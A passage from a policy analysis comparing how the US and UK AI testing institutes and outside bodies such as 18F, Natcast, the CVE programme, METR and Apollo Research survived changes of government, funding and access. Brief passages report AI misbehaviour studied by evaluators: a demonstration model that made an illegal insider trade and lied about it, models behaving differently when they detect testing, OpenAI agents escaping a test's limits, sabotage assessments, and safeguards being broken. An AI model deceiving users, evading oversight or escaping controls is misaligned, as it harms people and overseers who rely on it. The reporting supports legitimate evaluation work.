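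When the presidency next changes hands, career scientists at a standards agency can plausibly present themselves to the new administration as neutral. Officials who worked from the White House under the previous president will find that harder, and many White House staff leave with the president. Cairncross's departure shows that a reporting line to one person can end even before the president changes.

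The testers could still brief the White House every day if a director at NIST, with a fixed term, decided what to publish. Under the reported arrangement, they have access to decision-makers but are also controlled by them, and most of the benefits come from the access.

### The five components at the end of 2026

| Component | Compared with January 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Weaker at the top, unclear below | No permanent director; departures of unknown size |
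| Access to models | Stronger | Agreements with five companies instead of two |
| Methods and computing | Somewhat stronger | Private benchmarks and a tested way to combine scores |
| Money and legal authority | Still weak | Small budget, no statute, and the NSA decides which models are covered |
| Freedom to report findings | Weaker | A White House pause, with no American model evaluated in public since |

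Staffing is the hardest to score. The Associated Press mentions departures without giving a number. The testers finished the GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, during the publishing pause and shortly before Fall resigned, so a capable group was still there in July. It is unknown whether that group has shrunk since then.

The institute's access to models looks strong partly because the companies want it to be. By August, OpenAI had called for more money and support for the institute. But a company that gives a model to the NSA under the June order may see less reason to give it to the institute as well, and no law would stop it from choosing only one.

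## The UK institute under three prime ministers

The UK institute has kept its budget and its freedom to publish largely intact through a change of governing party, a change of prime minister and the abolition of its parent department. The White House, not a British minister, caused the institute's worst setback, the loss of early access to new American models for a few weeks in autumn 2026.

### From Sunak to Starmer

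The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls in The Star that the pace of AI progress had surprised even them. His government gave the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, £100 million and chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. The institute's founding paper promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

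A promise like that does not bind the next government, and Labour cancelled other Conservative technology plans. In August 2024, a month after taking office, it shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million to expand the national pool of AI computers, which the institute also uses. The change of party may have reduced the institute's future computing power, but Labour left the institute's budget unchanged and kept Hogarth as chair.

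Labour objected that the institute was too weak. In its 2024 manifesto, the party promised binding rules for the handful of companies building the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. He also planned to turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day.

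### What the renaming added and removed

Three months later, on 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed the institute at a security conference in Munich. "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," he said in that day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle (2025) gave a fuller explanation ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee.

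| Subject | Announcement in February 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Still the main focus | Kept |
| Loss of human control over AI | In the speech and letter, but not the press release | Kept |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crime | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office | Added |
| Military science | Work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | Added or expanded |
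| Foreign and open models | Instruction to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" | Added |
| Bias and freedom of speech | No longer a focus | Removed |

The defence partnership may not have been entirely new. The press release presented it as part of the change, but Kyle wrote in the letter that the institute's scientists were already collaborating closely with the laboratory.

The press release omitted loss of control, which misled at least one reporter. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at the danger of AI "running amok". But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" and listed it as part of the institute's research.

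Kyle's claim of continuity was wrong on bias. He told the Munich audience that the institute's staff were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", as if they had never worked on the subject. Sunak's government had asked the institute to study AI's effects on society, including bias, and Meyer notes that it had invited grant applications on these topics. In February 2024 the Guardian reported some of the institute's early findings, including that an image generator asked for a poor white person mostly produced people who were not white.

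Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told Meyer that the narrower remit could leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. The government's answer, in Kyle's letter, was that his department dealt with bias through its work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition that had shared less than £500,000 among four projects the previous May. Neither programme gave anyone early access to a company's model, so the government had nobody obviously placed to look for bias before release.

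The AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the new partners. Khlaaf (2025), its chief AI scientist, welcomed the prospect of research into the dangers of using AI in defence, but warned against superficial checks that would give these systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She also wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government left itself open to this criticism by announcing, in the same press release, an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the UK institute tests, to explore using AI in public services.

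So far there is little sign that the testing is superficial. Kyle said in Munich that the institute had got past the safeguards of every model it tested. The conflict of interest remains, because the institute depends on the companies' goodwill for access and the wider government now wants their help with other things.

Hogarth replied to the critics that the institute had focused on security "from the start". This differs from what Kyle claimed, but it fairly describes most of the institute's work.

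### The published tests before and after

The institute's first large set of results, from May 2024, covered five unnamed models. Testers asked the models questions about chemistry and biology, set them hacking problems, gave them longer tasks to attempt on their own and tried to break their safeguards. The joint tests with the US institute late that year covered mostly the same areas.

The AI Security Institute went on testing for the same dangers after it was renamed, and it kept some of its work on society. It published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which found that chatbots can change political opinions, according to The Star. A narrowly focused security agency would probably have dropped that subject. The institute also studies whether models detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which bears directly on loss of control.

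Kyle said in Munich that the government could not discuss the results of its work on foreign models publicly and would share them with allies. But by autumn 2026 the institute had published a comparison of hacking skills in which two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

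The US institute estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind across five subjects. That figure is not directly comparable with the British results, but the US hacking scores also put the model further behind than the British ones do. A government with only one of these teams would not know how much the result depends on the method.

The best recent evidence of the institute's skill is its report of 1 December 2026 on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Testers had them attack the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network had strong protections and no planted way in, so the models had to find weaknesses its builders had not intended. Both compromised it without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

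The result does not mean that the models could do the same to any real company, because no defenders were fighting back and OpenAI's safeguards were off. A setup error, which the institute itself disclosed, also gave the models more starting access than planned.

The report is still strong evidence of testing capacity. The institute was skilled enough to build a network that earlier models could not beat, and had access to versions of the models that would not refuse. It then published a worrying result about a named American company, which the US institute had not done since its June pause.

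The institute is also free to speak about policy, at least when ministers agree with it. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, wrote publicly to the prime minister at the end of November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. But the letter helped Burnham, who was calling for international action on AI the same day, so a finding that embarrassed him would better test the institute's freedom to speak.

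### Kendall, Burnham and a new home

Kyle moved to the business department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him. The institute does not seem to have been a high priority for her. At her first hearing before the science committee, Kendall told MPs that her first priority was to use science and technology to grow the economy (UK Parliament transcript). When she left ten months later, Young (2026) reviewed her record in *Liz Kendall exits government as her tech department faces the axe* and highlighted a state-backed AI investment scheme, a £1.1 billion plan for AI chips and a ban on social media for under-16s.

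This lack of attention did the institute no visible harm. In the month Kendall took over, Adam Beaumont, a former head of AI at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, became its interim director. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had tested two of Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, before their release.

Burnham changed much more in his first week. His government moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, together with a taskforce on AI strategy, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The taskforce exists to promote growth and improve public services, so the institute now sits beside a unit that promotes the use of AI, as it did in DSIT.

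Although the structure was new, the people in charge had held related government posts before. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who now attends Cabinet, had covered the institute in a junior post under Starmer, according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026). Patrick Vallance, who chairs the taskforce, had been a science minister in DSIT.

The move may still have slowed work down. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, quotes a consultant who did not expect to get any work done with officials before September or October. He also doubts whether Narayan controls much of AI policy from day to day, since Burnham spread it over several departments, with cybersecurity policy, for example, going to the culture department. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic, in SC Magazine UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact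 Cybersecurity*, asks whether AI and cyber policy can stay coordinated after the split, but thinks the move gives the institute more direct influence across government.

The institute itself shows small signs of disruption. The Business and Trade Committee complained to "Henry", evidently Henry de Zoete, that it had asked for a meeting in July, waited almost two months for an answer, and was then offered a date in the parliamentary recess. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT, four months after Burnham had abolished the department.

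The loss of senior people matters more. Jade Leung, who had helped build the institute's research programme, stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives personal circumstances as the reason, and she remains an adviser. By October, Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) was describing Geoffrey Irving as a "former" chief scientist. Nothing links either change to Burnham's reorganisation. But within a few months, the institute had lost the full-time work of two people who would be very hard to replace, and the December report is encouraging partly because it came after those losses.

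### Losing access to American models

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays the report and an official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had told the US institute in June to stop publishing.

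Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organisations. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute.

The White House reversed its position by 11 October, according to the Telegraph. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) adds that the administration and the two companies did not immediately comment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic was already withholding Mythos 5.1 when the first report appeared.

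Butcher cites a Telegraph report that Narayan had lobbied privately to restore access. If the lobbying led to the White House's reversal, having a minister in Cabinet helped the institute within three months of the reorganisation. But the White House has not explained the reversal and could make the same request again.

Throughout the interruption, the institute kept its staff, money, computers and test methods. It could still test Chinese models and anything already public, but it lost the chance to find faults in new American models before release. Job security for its staff in London would not have restored that access.

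### What the grants buy

The institute also funds outside researchers through three main programmes. Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology secretary, announced the first in May 2024, and the Labour government opened it that October.

| Programme | Money | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants (2024) | £8.5 million planned, £4 million in the first round | Researchers studying AI's risks to systems such as health care and finance; up to £200,000 each |
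| Challenge Fund (2025) | £5 million | Universities and non-profits working on safeguards, control and similar problems; up to £200,000 each |
| Alignment Project (2025) | £15 million at launch, £27 million by February 2026 | 60 projects in eight countries in the first round; up to £1 million each |

The three add up to about £40 million, but the British government does not pay all of it. The Alignment Project's other backers include Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million. Their funding gives the project some protection if the British government cuts its share. But some of these companies make models that the institute tests, so they are helping to fund their evaluator's research programme, the kind of tie that Khlaaf wanted evaluators to avoid.

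Most of this money funds research rather than testing skill. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and some of their work is pure mathematics. A mathematician with one of these grants could not take over the anthrax tests if a government closed the institute. The Challenge Fund does more to build testing skill, since people who study safeguards have to know how to break them. But after university overheads, £200,000 pays for roughly one experienced specialist for a year, and a grant does not include access to unreleased models or secret intelligence.

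The grants do help indirectly, by producing new methods and training people whom the institute might later hire, but they also take up staff time. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to deepen its research on a few international safety problems, but advise it not to become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and it could easily overstretch them.

### Six times or eight times the American budget

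Published comparisons of the two institutes' budgets disagree. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times the American one, while the Associated Press puts it at eight times. The estimates differ mainly because they count different things in the American budget.

The British government has said the institute's budget is £66 million a year, or about $88 million at the exchange rate The Star used.

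| American money counted | US total | UK budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Congress only, 2026 | $10 million | 8.8 |
| Congress and the modernisation fund, 2026 | $15 million | 5.9 |
| White House request for 2027 | $27 million | 3.3 |

Transformer's ratio is better for comparing what the institutes can spend this year, but the other ratio is better for comparing their regular funding, because the modernisation money runs out. Both ratios will be out of date if Congress grants the 2027 request.

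The UK institute's funding is also more predictable than that of its US counterpart. In its June 2025 Spending Review, the Treasury set aside £240 million for the institute over several years, while the US institute depends on Congress for funding each year.

The difference in staff is smaller. The Star counts roughly 100 employees, about three times the earlier estimate of 33 for the US institute. Even if all 100 earned £145,000, the maximum for staff below the senior leaders, salaries would total £14.5 million. Adding 30% for pensions and taxes brings that to about £19 million, less than a third of the budget. The rest can pay for computing, contracts and grants, which an institute with a $15 million budget can barely afford.

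The UK institute's extra resources seem to have helped it find more vulnerabilities than its US counterpart. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the US institute. This evidence is only suggestive, because the companies may have kept some US findings confidential.

### The promise of a law

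Labour has not kept its promise to put the institute on a statutory footing. As of early December 2026, more than two years after the manifesto, the government had neither made the testing agreements binding nor turned the institute into an arm's-length body.

Kyle changed his tone within three months of making the promise. In Munich he assured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access". Ministers have since given much the same answer whenever MPs have raised the subject. In a May 2026 exchange on Westminster Brief, an MP asked whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough. The minister pointed to existing rules that apply when people use AI, and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Neither would give the institute a right to see a model before release.

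In September, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pressed Narayan for an update on AI safety after OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). A month later, Burnham's government was still struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should cover, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Narayan planned to tighten a cybersecurity bill, but the changes concern how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. Burnham's own priority is an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027.

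A law would help most against a company that chose to stop cooperating. Parliament could require developers to let the institute test a model before they sell it in Britain. The law would help less in a repeat of September 2026, because it could require a company to share a model that the American government had told it not to share. The company might find it easiest to release the model in Britain late or not at all. A law would also make the institute harder to close, although a government with a secure majority in the Commons could repeal it.

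### Why the British institute has been steadier

Funding explains the quality of the institute's work better than its survival. The US institute also survived, with far less money. And a large budget can attract cuts, as when Labour shelved the computing projects. Labour spared the institute, so its budget is better seen as a result of political support than as a separate cause of stability.

Pay explains less than it seems to. The institute's salary limit of £145,000 is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the 2025 ceiling on ordinary US federal salaries. That is high for the British civil service, but many recruits from AI companies come only for a limited time, which some call a "tour of duty", so the institute has to keep replacing them. Recruiting well helps it do that but does little to stop people leaving.

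The institute's history suggests that it survived because both main parties supported it. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, founded it as prime minister and still defends it in interviews. Labour campaigned to give it more power. Its current director, de Zoete, advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street and now works for a Labour prime minister. In Washington, by contrast, the White House reportedly forced out a director over a previous job at Anthropic.

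However, the institute has stayed safe because none of the three prime ministers wanted to harm it. Cross-party support helps to explain why, but it has never had to stop a prime minister who did, and it would give the institute little protection from one. British ministers could close the institute without asking Parliament, so its supporters in the opposition could only object. In the United States, by contrast, members of both parties in Congress kept funding the American institute while the administration was threatening NIST's staff, and the president could not simply overrule them.

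The institute's stability is therefore poor evidence that an in-house team can withstand a hostile government. The only hostile decision it has faced came from abroad, and it lost access to new models almost immediately. Unless ministers legislate first, the institute will enter the next general election, due by August 2029, with no more legal protection than it had under Sunak.

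## What happened to expertise held outside government

The Trump administration cut both in-house technical teams and outside bodies in 2025, which allows a rough comparison. Being outside government did not reliably protect an organization. A semiconductor non-profit that depended on federal money closed within weeks of a letter from the commerce secretary, much as a government software team had closed overnight six months earlier. But the best-known independent AI evaluators kept their staff and their access to models through the changes of governing party in both countries, largely because donors, investors and customers paid for most of their work.

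### 18F, closed overnight

18F was a team of engineers and designers in the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the US government. The team helped other agencies build and buy software. The Obama administration launched it in March 2014, and it completed 455 projects for 34 agencies in its first ten years (Federal News Network, *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*, 2025). Its best-known project was probably the free tax-filing website it helped create (Eaves and Hartley, *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*, 2025).

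At about 1 a.m. on Saturday 1 March 2025, the head of GSA's technology division emailed 18F's staff that their office was "non-critical" and that GSA was eliminating it. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) puts the team at around 90 people, while Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) counts about 85 dismissal notices. FedScoop notes that Elon Musk had written weeks earlier that the group had been "deleted".

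GSA treated the closure as a reduction in force, which requires notice, but it put the whole team on leave and locked them out of their computers. TechRadar's *US government cuts key software division without warning* quotes a statement in which the team wrote that they had "no chance to assist in an orderly transition". The notice rules protected their pay for a while, but the agencies they were helping lost them the same day. *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE, former staff claim* (Heckman, 2025) reports that 80 former employees filed a class appeal with the Merit Systems Protection Board in May, arguing that GSA had not followed the layoff rules. Even if they won, the projects they had left would have continued without them.

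18F recovered its costs by charging the agencies it worked for. A former employee quoted in The Stack's *Organisation dedicated to finding federal IT savings abolished by DOGE* called its cost to government "negligible". An independent consultancy with dozens of customers can survive losing one, but 18F's customers couldn't protect it, because GSA employed the whole team and could close it whatever the other agencies wanted. 18F also had older enemies and weaknesses, including critical inspector general audits in its early years, so the change of president doesn't fully explain the closure.

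### Natcast and its ten-year agreement

A 2021 law required the Department of Commerce to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies, universities and government would do research together. The Biden administration decided that a new non-profit, Natcast, should run it. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the funding at $7.4 billion under agreements signed between November 2023 and January 2025. (The Department of Commerce announced only the January award, of up to $6.3 billion.)

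Natcast's founders wanted it to outlast several presidents. A former member of the department's industry advisory committee told Zhang (2025, *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans*) that independence was meant to keep the organisation "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding". One model was imec, a Belgian research centre that began in 1984 on government money alone and by 2024 got 75% of its budget from industry. Natcast had about two years to make the same change, but in August 2025 virtually all of its funding was still federal.

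On paper, Natcast had better protection than almost any contractor or grantee. The final agreement, signed four days before Trump's inauguration, made it the centre's operator for ten years. The agreement required the government to pay Natcast every year and whenever it reached certain milestones, and left out the government's usual power to terminate for convenience.

On 25 August 2025, Lutnick avoided these terms by declaring that the agreement had never been valid (Lutnick, 2025). His letter to Natcast's chief executive relied on the Government Corporation Control Act, which lets an agency create a corporation to act as an agency only if a law specifically allows it. Lutnick argued that the Biden administration had created Natcast for that purpose without legal authorisation. It had chosen the committee that selected Natcast's board and written a 250-page guide to setting up the organisation,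 including draft bylaws that Natcast copied almost word for word.

The legal objection had some merit, and Justice Department lawyers supported it. But Zhang notes that the department had informally told the Biden administration that the plan complied with the law. Commerce officials later told GAO that they had changed their approach to fit the new administration's priorities, which suggests that the objection was at least partly a way to make that change. Natcast could have contested the objection in court, but it had almost no other income and would have struggled to pay its staff while waiting for a ruling.

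The damage had started well before the letter. People who had served on Natcast's board or overseen it from government anonymously told Zhang that Commerce's leaders stopped approving its plans as soon as Trump took office. This held up its research agenda, new awards and three planned research facilities. Natcast (2025) confirmed in a letter to its members that the department had to approve its operating budget and the release of money for major projects. Limits on the government's power to cancel the agreement therefore gave Natcast little protection, because officials could stop most of the work by withholding approval.

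Natcast laid off its staff and ceased operations in September, with two weeks' notice according to Goetzel, who had helped plan its investment fund and so has a stake in its reputation. The government recovered most of what it had paid out. GAO found that $64.1 million, less than 1% of the award, went to closing costs such as leases. The larger losses were the team and at least two years of planning. New York's $825 million project to give researchers access to advanced chipmaking machines also lost its federal award.

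The semiconductor centre still exists in law. In April 2026 Commerce published a charter under which it would run the centre itself, but by May it had not spoken to the defence and energy departments or the National Science Foundation, which are all supposed to take part. One former official thought NIST would need 200 to 300 people to carry out Natcast's plans. Most of the Commerce staff who had overseen the centre had already left. The statute required Commerce to have a centre but did not name Natcast as the operator, so it could not keep Natcast's specialists together.

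Goetzel advises building something that private funders would pay for if the government withdrew. That is difficult if other funders' commitments depend on the government's. California had promised more than $25 million for a design project to Natcast specifically, so Natcast's closure put that money at risk too.

### The catalogue of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that companies, governments and security researchers know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for federal agencies, has maintained the catalogue since 1999. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it.

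In April 2025 the CVE catalogue almost stopped taking new entries because its funding contract was about to expire. *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that the $57.8 million agreement was due to end on 16 April unless the government exercised an option to extend it. The day before, MITRE confirmed that the money was about to run out. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the website would stay online but would add no new flaws (*Funding expires for key cyber vulnerability database*, 2025). Existing entries would have remained useful, but users would have had no common numbers for newly found flaws.

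CISA exercised the option that night, extending MITRE's CVE contract by 11 months (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). Private companies and intelligence agencies rely on the CVE catalogue, and the prospect of losing it had caused immediate public alarm. Natcast had few such users because it had not finished building what it was supposed to offer.

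It is unclear why CISA left the decision so late. The agency was facing deep budget and staff cuts, but it called the catalogue a priority and moved quickly to save it, so confusion seems a more likely cause than hostility. The episode therefore suggests that a contract can fail even when the government wants to keep it, but it is weak evidence of how a contract fares under a government that wants to end it.

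Members of the catalogue's board responded by launching a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to reduce the catalogue's dependence on one government sponsor, according to eSecurity Planet. But it was firmer funding from that same sponsor that ended the immediate danger. Brumfield reports in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract and that, according to unnamed sources, the programme now seems to have a protected line in CISA's budget. The board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to minutes quoted by CSO. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* still lists CISA as the sponsor.

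The government also needs people who can oversee work like this, and CISA has lost one of its most experienced. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's response to software flaws, was leaving in autumn 2026 after nearly six years. A month earlier, CISA had published a plan to improve the catalogue's data. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that outside experts were sceptical, partly because CISA had not released the baseline measurements needed to judge progress.

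In spring 2025, MITRE itself announced 442 layoffs in Virginia after the administration cancelled more than $28 million of its other contracts. Working for many agencies helps MITRE if one of them changes its plans, but much less when a single administration is cutting spending at all of them.

### Surveys rescued by a foundation

The Demographic and Health Surveys collect information from households in low- and middle-income countries on subjects such as child deaths, nutrition and HIV. In many countries, they were the only source of this information. USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had supported more than 400 surveys in over 90 countries since 1984, according to PRB's *Collaborating for Action on the Future of Demographic and Health Surveys* (2025). ICF, an American consulting company, ran the programme under a $236.8 million contract that was supposed to last from 2024 to 2029.

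The US government terminated the Demographic and Health Surveys programme on 24 February 2025. According to the New York Times' *Trump Administration Ends Global Health Research Program* (2025), an email the next day told its administrators that the programme was ended "for the convenience of the U.S. Government", with immediate effect, and ordered them to stop all work. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that more than two dozen surveys were under way. ICF, the contractor, had no right to continue, although about four years remained on its contract.

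For several months, researchers could not obtain the data. Volunteers at the Data Rescue Project copied the summary figures to a public archive but could not save the individual records, which only approved users could see (Data Rescue Project's *Good News*). A testing institute's secret attack plans would be just as hard to save.

In July 2025 the Gates Foundation promised $39 million over three years, which made it the programme's largest donor, according to Devex. That is $13 million a year, a little over a quarter of the average of about $47 million under the cancelled contract. The survey organisation, the DHS Program, is using the grant to maintain its website, reopen access to its data and complete some surveys. Other donors and the countries themselves are paying to finish others, and new surveys have started in Nigeria and Kenya. PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic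 and Health Surveys Program* reports that funding gaps remained in May 2026.

The surveys' rescuers had several advantages that Natcast's supporters lacked. ICF had other business, so it survived the cancellation and could receive the new grant. The surveys had a 40-year reputation, and many governments used them in their own planning. United Nations agencies and national governments had already paid for part of the work. Even so, finding a large new donor took about five months, and a small company with no other income might have laid off all its staff by then.

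### Four cases side by side

| | Arrangement | Money | Staff affected | From decision to loss | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18F | In-house team | Fees from other agencies | All 85 to 90 | Hours | Closed |
| Natcast | Non-profit, almost entirely federally funded | $7.4 billion | All | About two weeks, after seven months of stalled approvals | Closed; Commerce plans to run the centre |
| CVE catalogue | Federal contract with a non-profit | $57.8 million | None reported | Saved the night before the contract expired | Running under a renegotiated contract |
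| Health surveys | Federal contract with a company | $236.8 million | Teams on more than two dozen surveys | At once | Running with less money and a new main donor |

The civil servants at 18F had far more formal job protection than ICF's employees, yet both groups had to stop work immediately. In practice, the government's control over computers, approvals and payments mattered more than the rules for ending employment or a contract. The same administration made all of these cuts within about seven months, so they resemble the version of the earlier 30-specialist example in which one decision covers every public funding line.

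Four hand-picked cases can't show whether contractors survive more often than civil servants. These cases became well known because something dramatic happened to them, while the hundreds of technical contracts that the government renewed as usual didn't make the news. Only one of the cases is an in-house team, and it had been an obvious target since Musk's post. The surveys lost their funding when the government dismantled USAID, so their cancellation tells us little about what officials thought of surveys. To estimate survival rates, researchers would need a full list of comparable teams from before January 2025, including those that nothing happened to.

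In these cases, teams lost money and working time first, while their methods lasted longer. 18F had published much of its code, the catalogue's old entries would have stayed online, and ICF still had its questionnaires and records. The surveys could restart mainly because enough people who knew how to use those materials were still available. A similar pause would do more harm in AI testing, because its methods go out of date within months.

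### Who pays the independent AI evaluators

A few groups outside government and AI companies test advanced AI models. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, is best known for measuring how long a software task an AI system can complete by itself. Donations provide most of its funding, including about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which collects money from wealthy donors for ambitious non-profit projects. METR accepts free model access and computing credits from AI companies but has not taken payment from them for its evaluations.

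Apollo Research, in London, specialises in studying whether AI models deceive the people who use or test them. It started in 2023 under the legal umbrella of another non-profit, Rethink Priorities, with grants from philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It also worked with the British government from its first year. At that year's Bletchley Park summit, the government's Frontier AI Taskforce showed Apollo's demonstration of a model that made an illegal insider trade and then lied about it.

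Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, is a for-profit company that tests how well models can hack. Its customers are AI developers, and in 2025 it announced that it had raised $80 million from investors. That money is safer from a change of president than a federal grant, but Irregular has a commercial reason not to upset the companies whose models it tests.

METR and Apollo seem to have received only a small part of their income from governments. The exact share is hard to determine because the two groups publish different amounts of detail about their finances, and some of their work with governments was unpaid. For example, both joined the consortium of more than 200 organisations that NIST set up in 2024, but received no grant for joining.

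Neither METR nor Apollo reported dismissing staff because of the changes of government in Britain in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, and both kept their access to models. In September 2024, under Biden, both tested OpenAI's o1 models before or around release, and in spring 2025, under Trump, both tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before release. Apollo also examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing that version. In October 2025 METR reviewed an internal Anthropic assessment of whether the company's models might sabotage its work, which gave METR more information about a developer than testing usually does.

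This is a good record, but nobody in government is known to have tried to stop METR or Apollo. A hostile administration could not cut the budget of a group that relies on donations, but it could ask American companies to stop sharing unreleased models, as the White House did in the UK institute's case. METR and Apollo would then keep their staff but lose much of the reason for their work.

Private money has its own risks. The Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, had received $1.25 million from the charitable arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, the centre decided to return the money. Donors can also lose interest, and a group that relies on large fixed-term gifts must regularly find replacements. These risks don't follow the electoral calendar, so donations can still help spread risk.

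### What a private tester cannot do alone

Outside groups can test Chinese models such as DeepSeek's without asking permission, because anyone can download them. But developers of the leading American models decide whether a tester sees a new model before the public does, for how long, and whether its safeguards are on. METR had about three weeks with early versions of o3 and o4-mini, which is little time to develop new tests or investigate strange results.

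Developers may also control what testers publish. When METR reported on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because OpenAI had shared confidential information. METR said its other published reports had not required such approval. The arrangement gave METR a better view of the model, but readers have to trust that OpenAI did not remove anything important. Apollo's advice against releasing the early Claude model became public because Anthropic printed it in an Anthropic document. Companies can therefore restrict what testers report, much as the White House restricted the US institute in June 2026, though companies usually do it through an agreement signed in advance.

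Like private testers, the US institute depends on developers' consent. They differ more in their access to secret information. American law classifies much of the information needed to judge whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon. Anthropic has worked on such tests with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. METR could not take over that work simply by hiring the people who did it. Those people would need security clearances, secure rooms and a government agency willing to sponsor both.

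If a government closed its institute, outside groups could replace only part of its testing capacity. They could continue testing how well models deceive people, complete long software tasks or hack a simulated network. In biology, private specialists can test models' laboratory knowledge but may lack governments' intelligence about real attackers. Outside groups cannot order a developer to fix a fault, although neither institute currently has that power.

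### NIST's contractors and partners

The Trump administration was still willing to work with some outside bodies. In December 2025, three months after Natcast closed, NIST announced $20 million for two AI centres run with MITRE. One is meant to help American manufacturers use AI, and the other to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The $20 million is more than the US institute's budget for 2026, though it may cover more than a year. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced an agreement with SRI International, another non-profit research organisation, for a centre on manufacturing quantum technologies.

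MITRE had advantages that Natcast lacked. It is decades old, works for administrations of both parties and has run a cybersecurity research centre for NIST since 2014. Natcast dated from the Biden administration, and Lutnick complained that most of its executives had worked for or formally advised the department under that administration. The new MITRE centres also serve the present administration's priorities, so they have not yet faced a president who dislikes their purpose. Their work on manufacturing and infrastructure may build some of the skills that AI testing needs, but it is very different from red teaming an unreleased chatbot.

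NIST can change what its partners work on without paying or dismissing them. In March 2025 it sent members of its AI consortium a revised agreement that dropped references to "AI safety" and added a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". A member that disagreed could leave without losing funding, since it received none, but it would lose its place in NIST's joint work.

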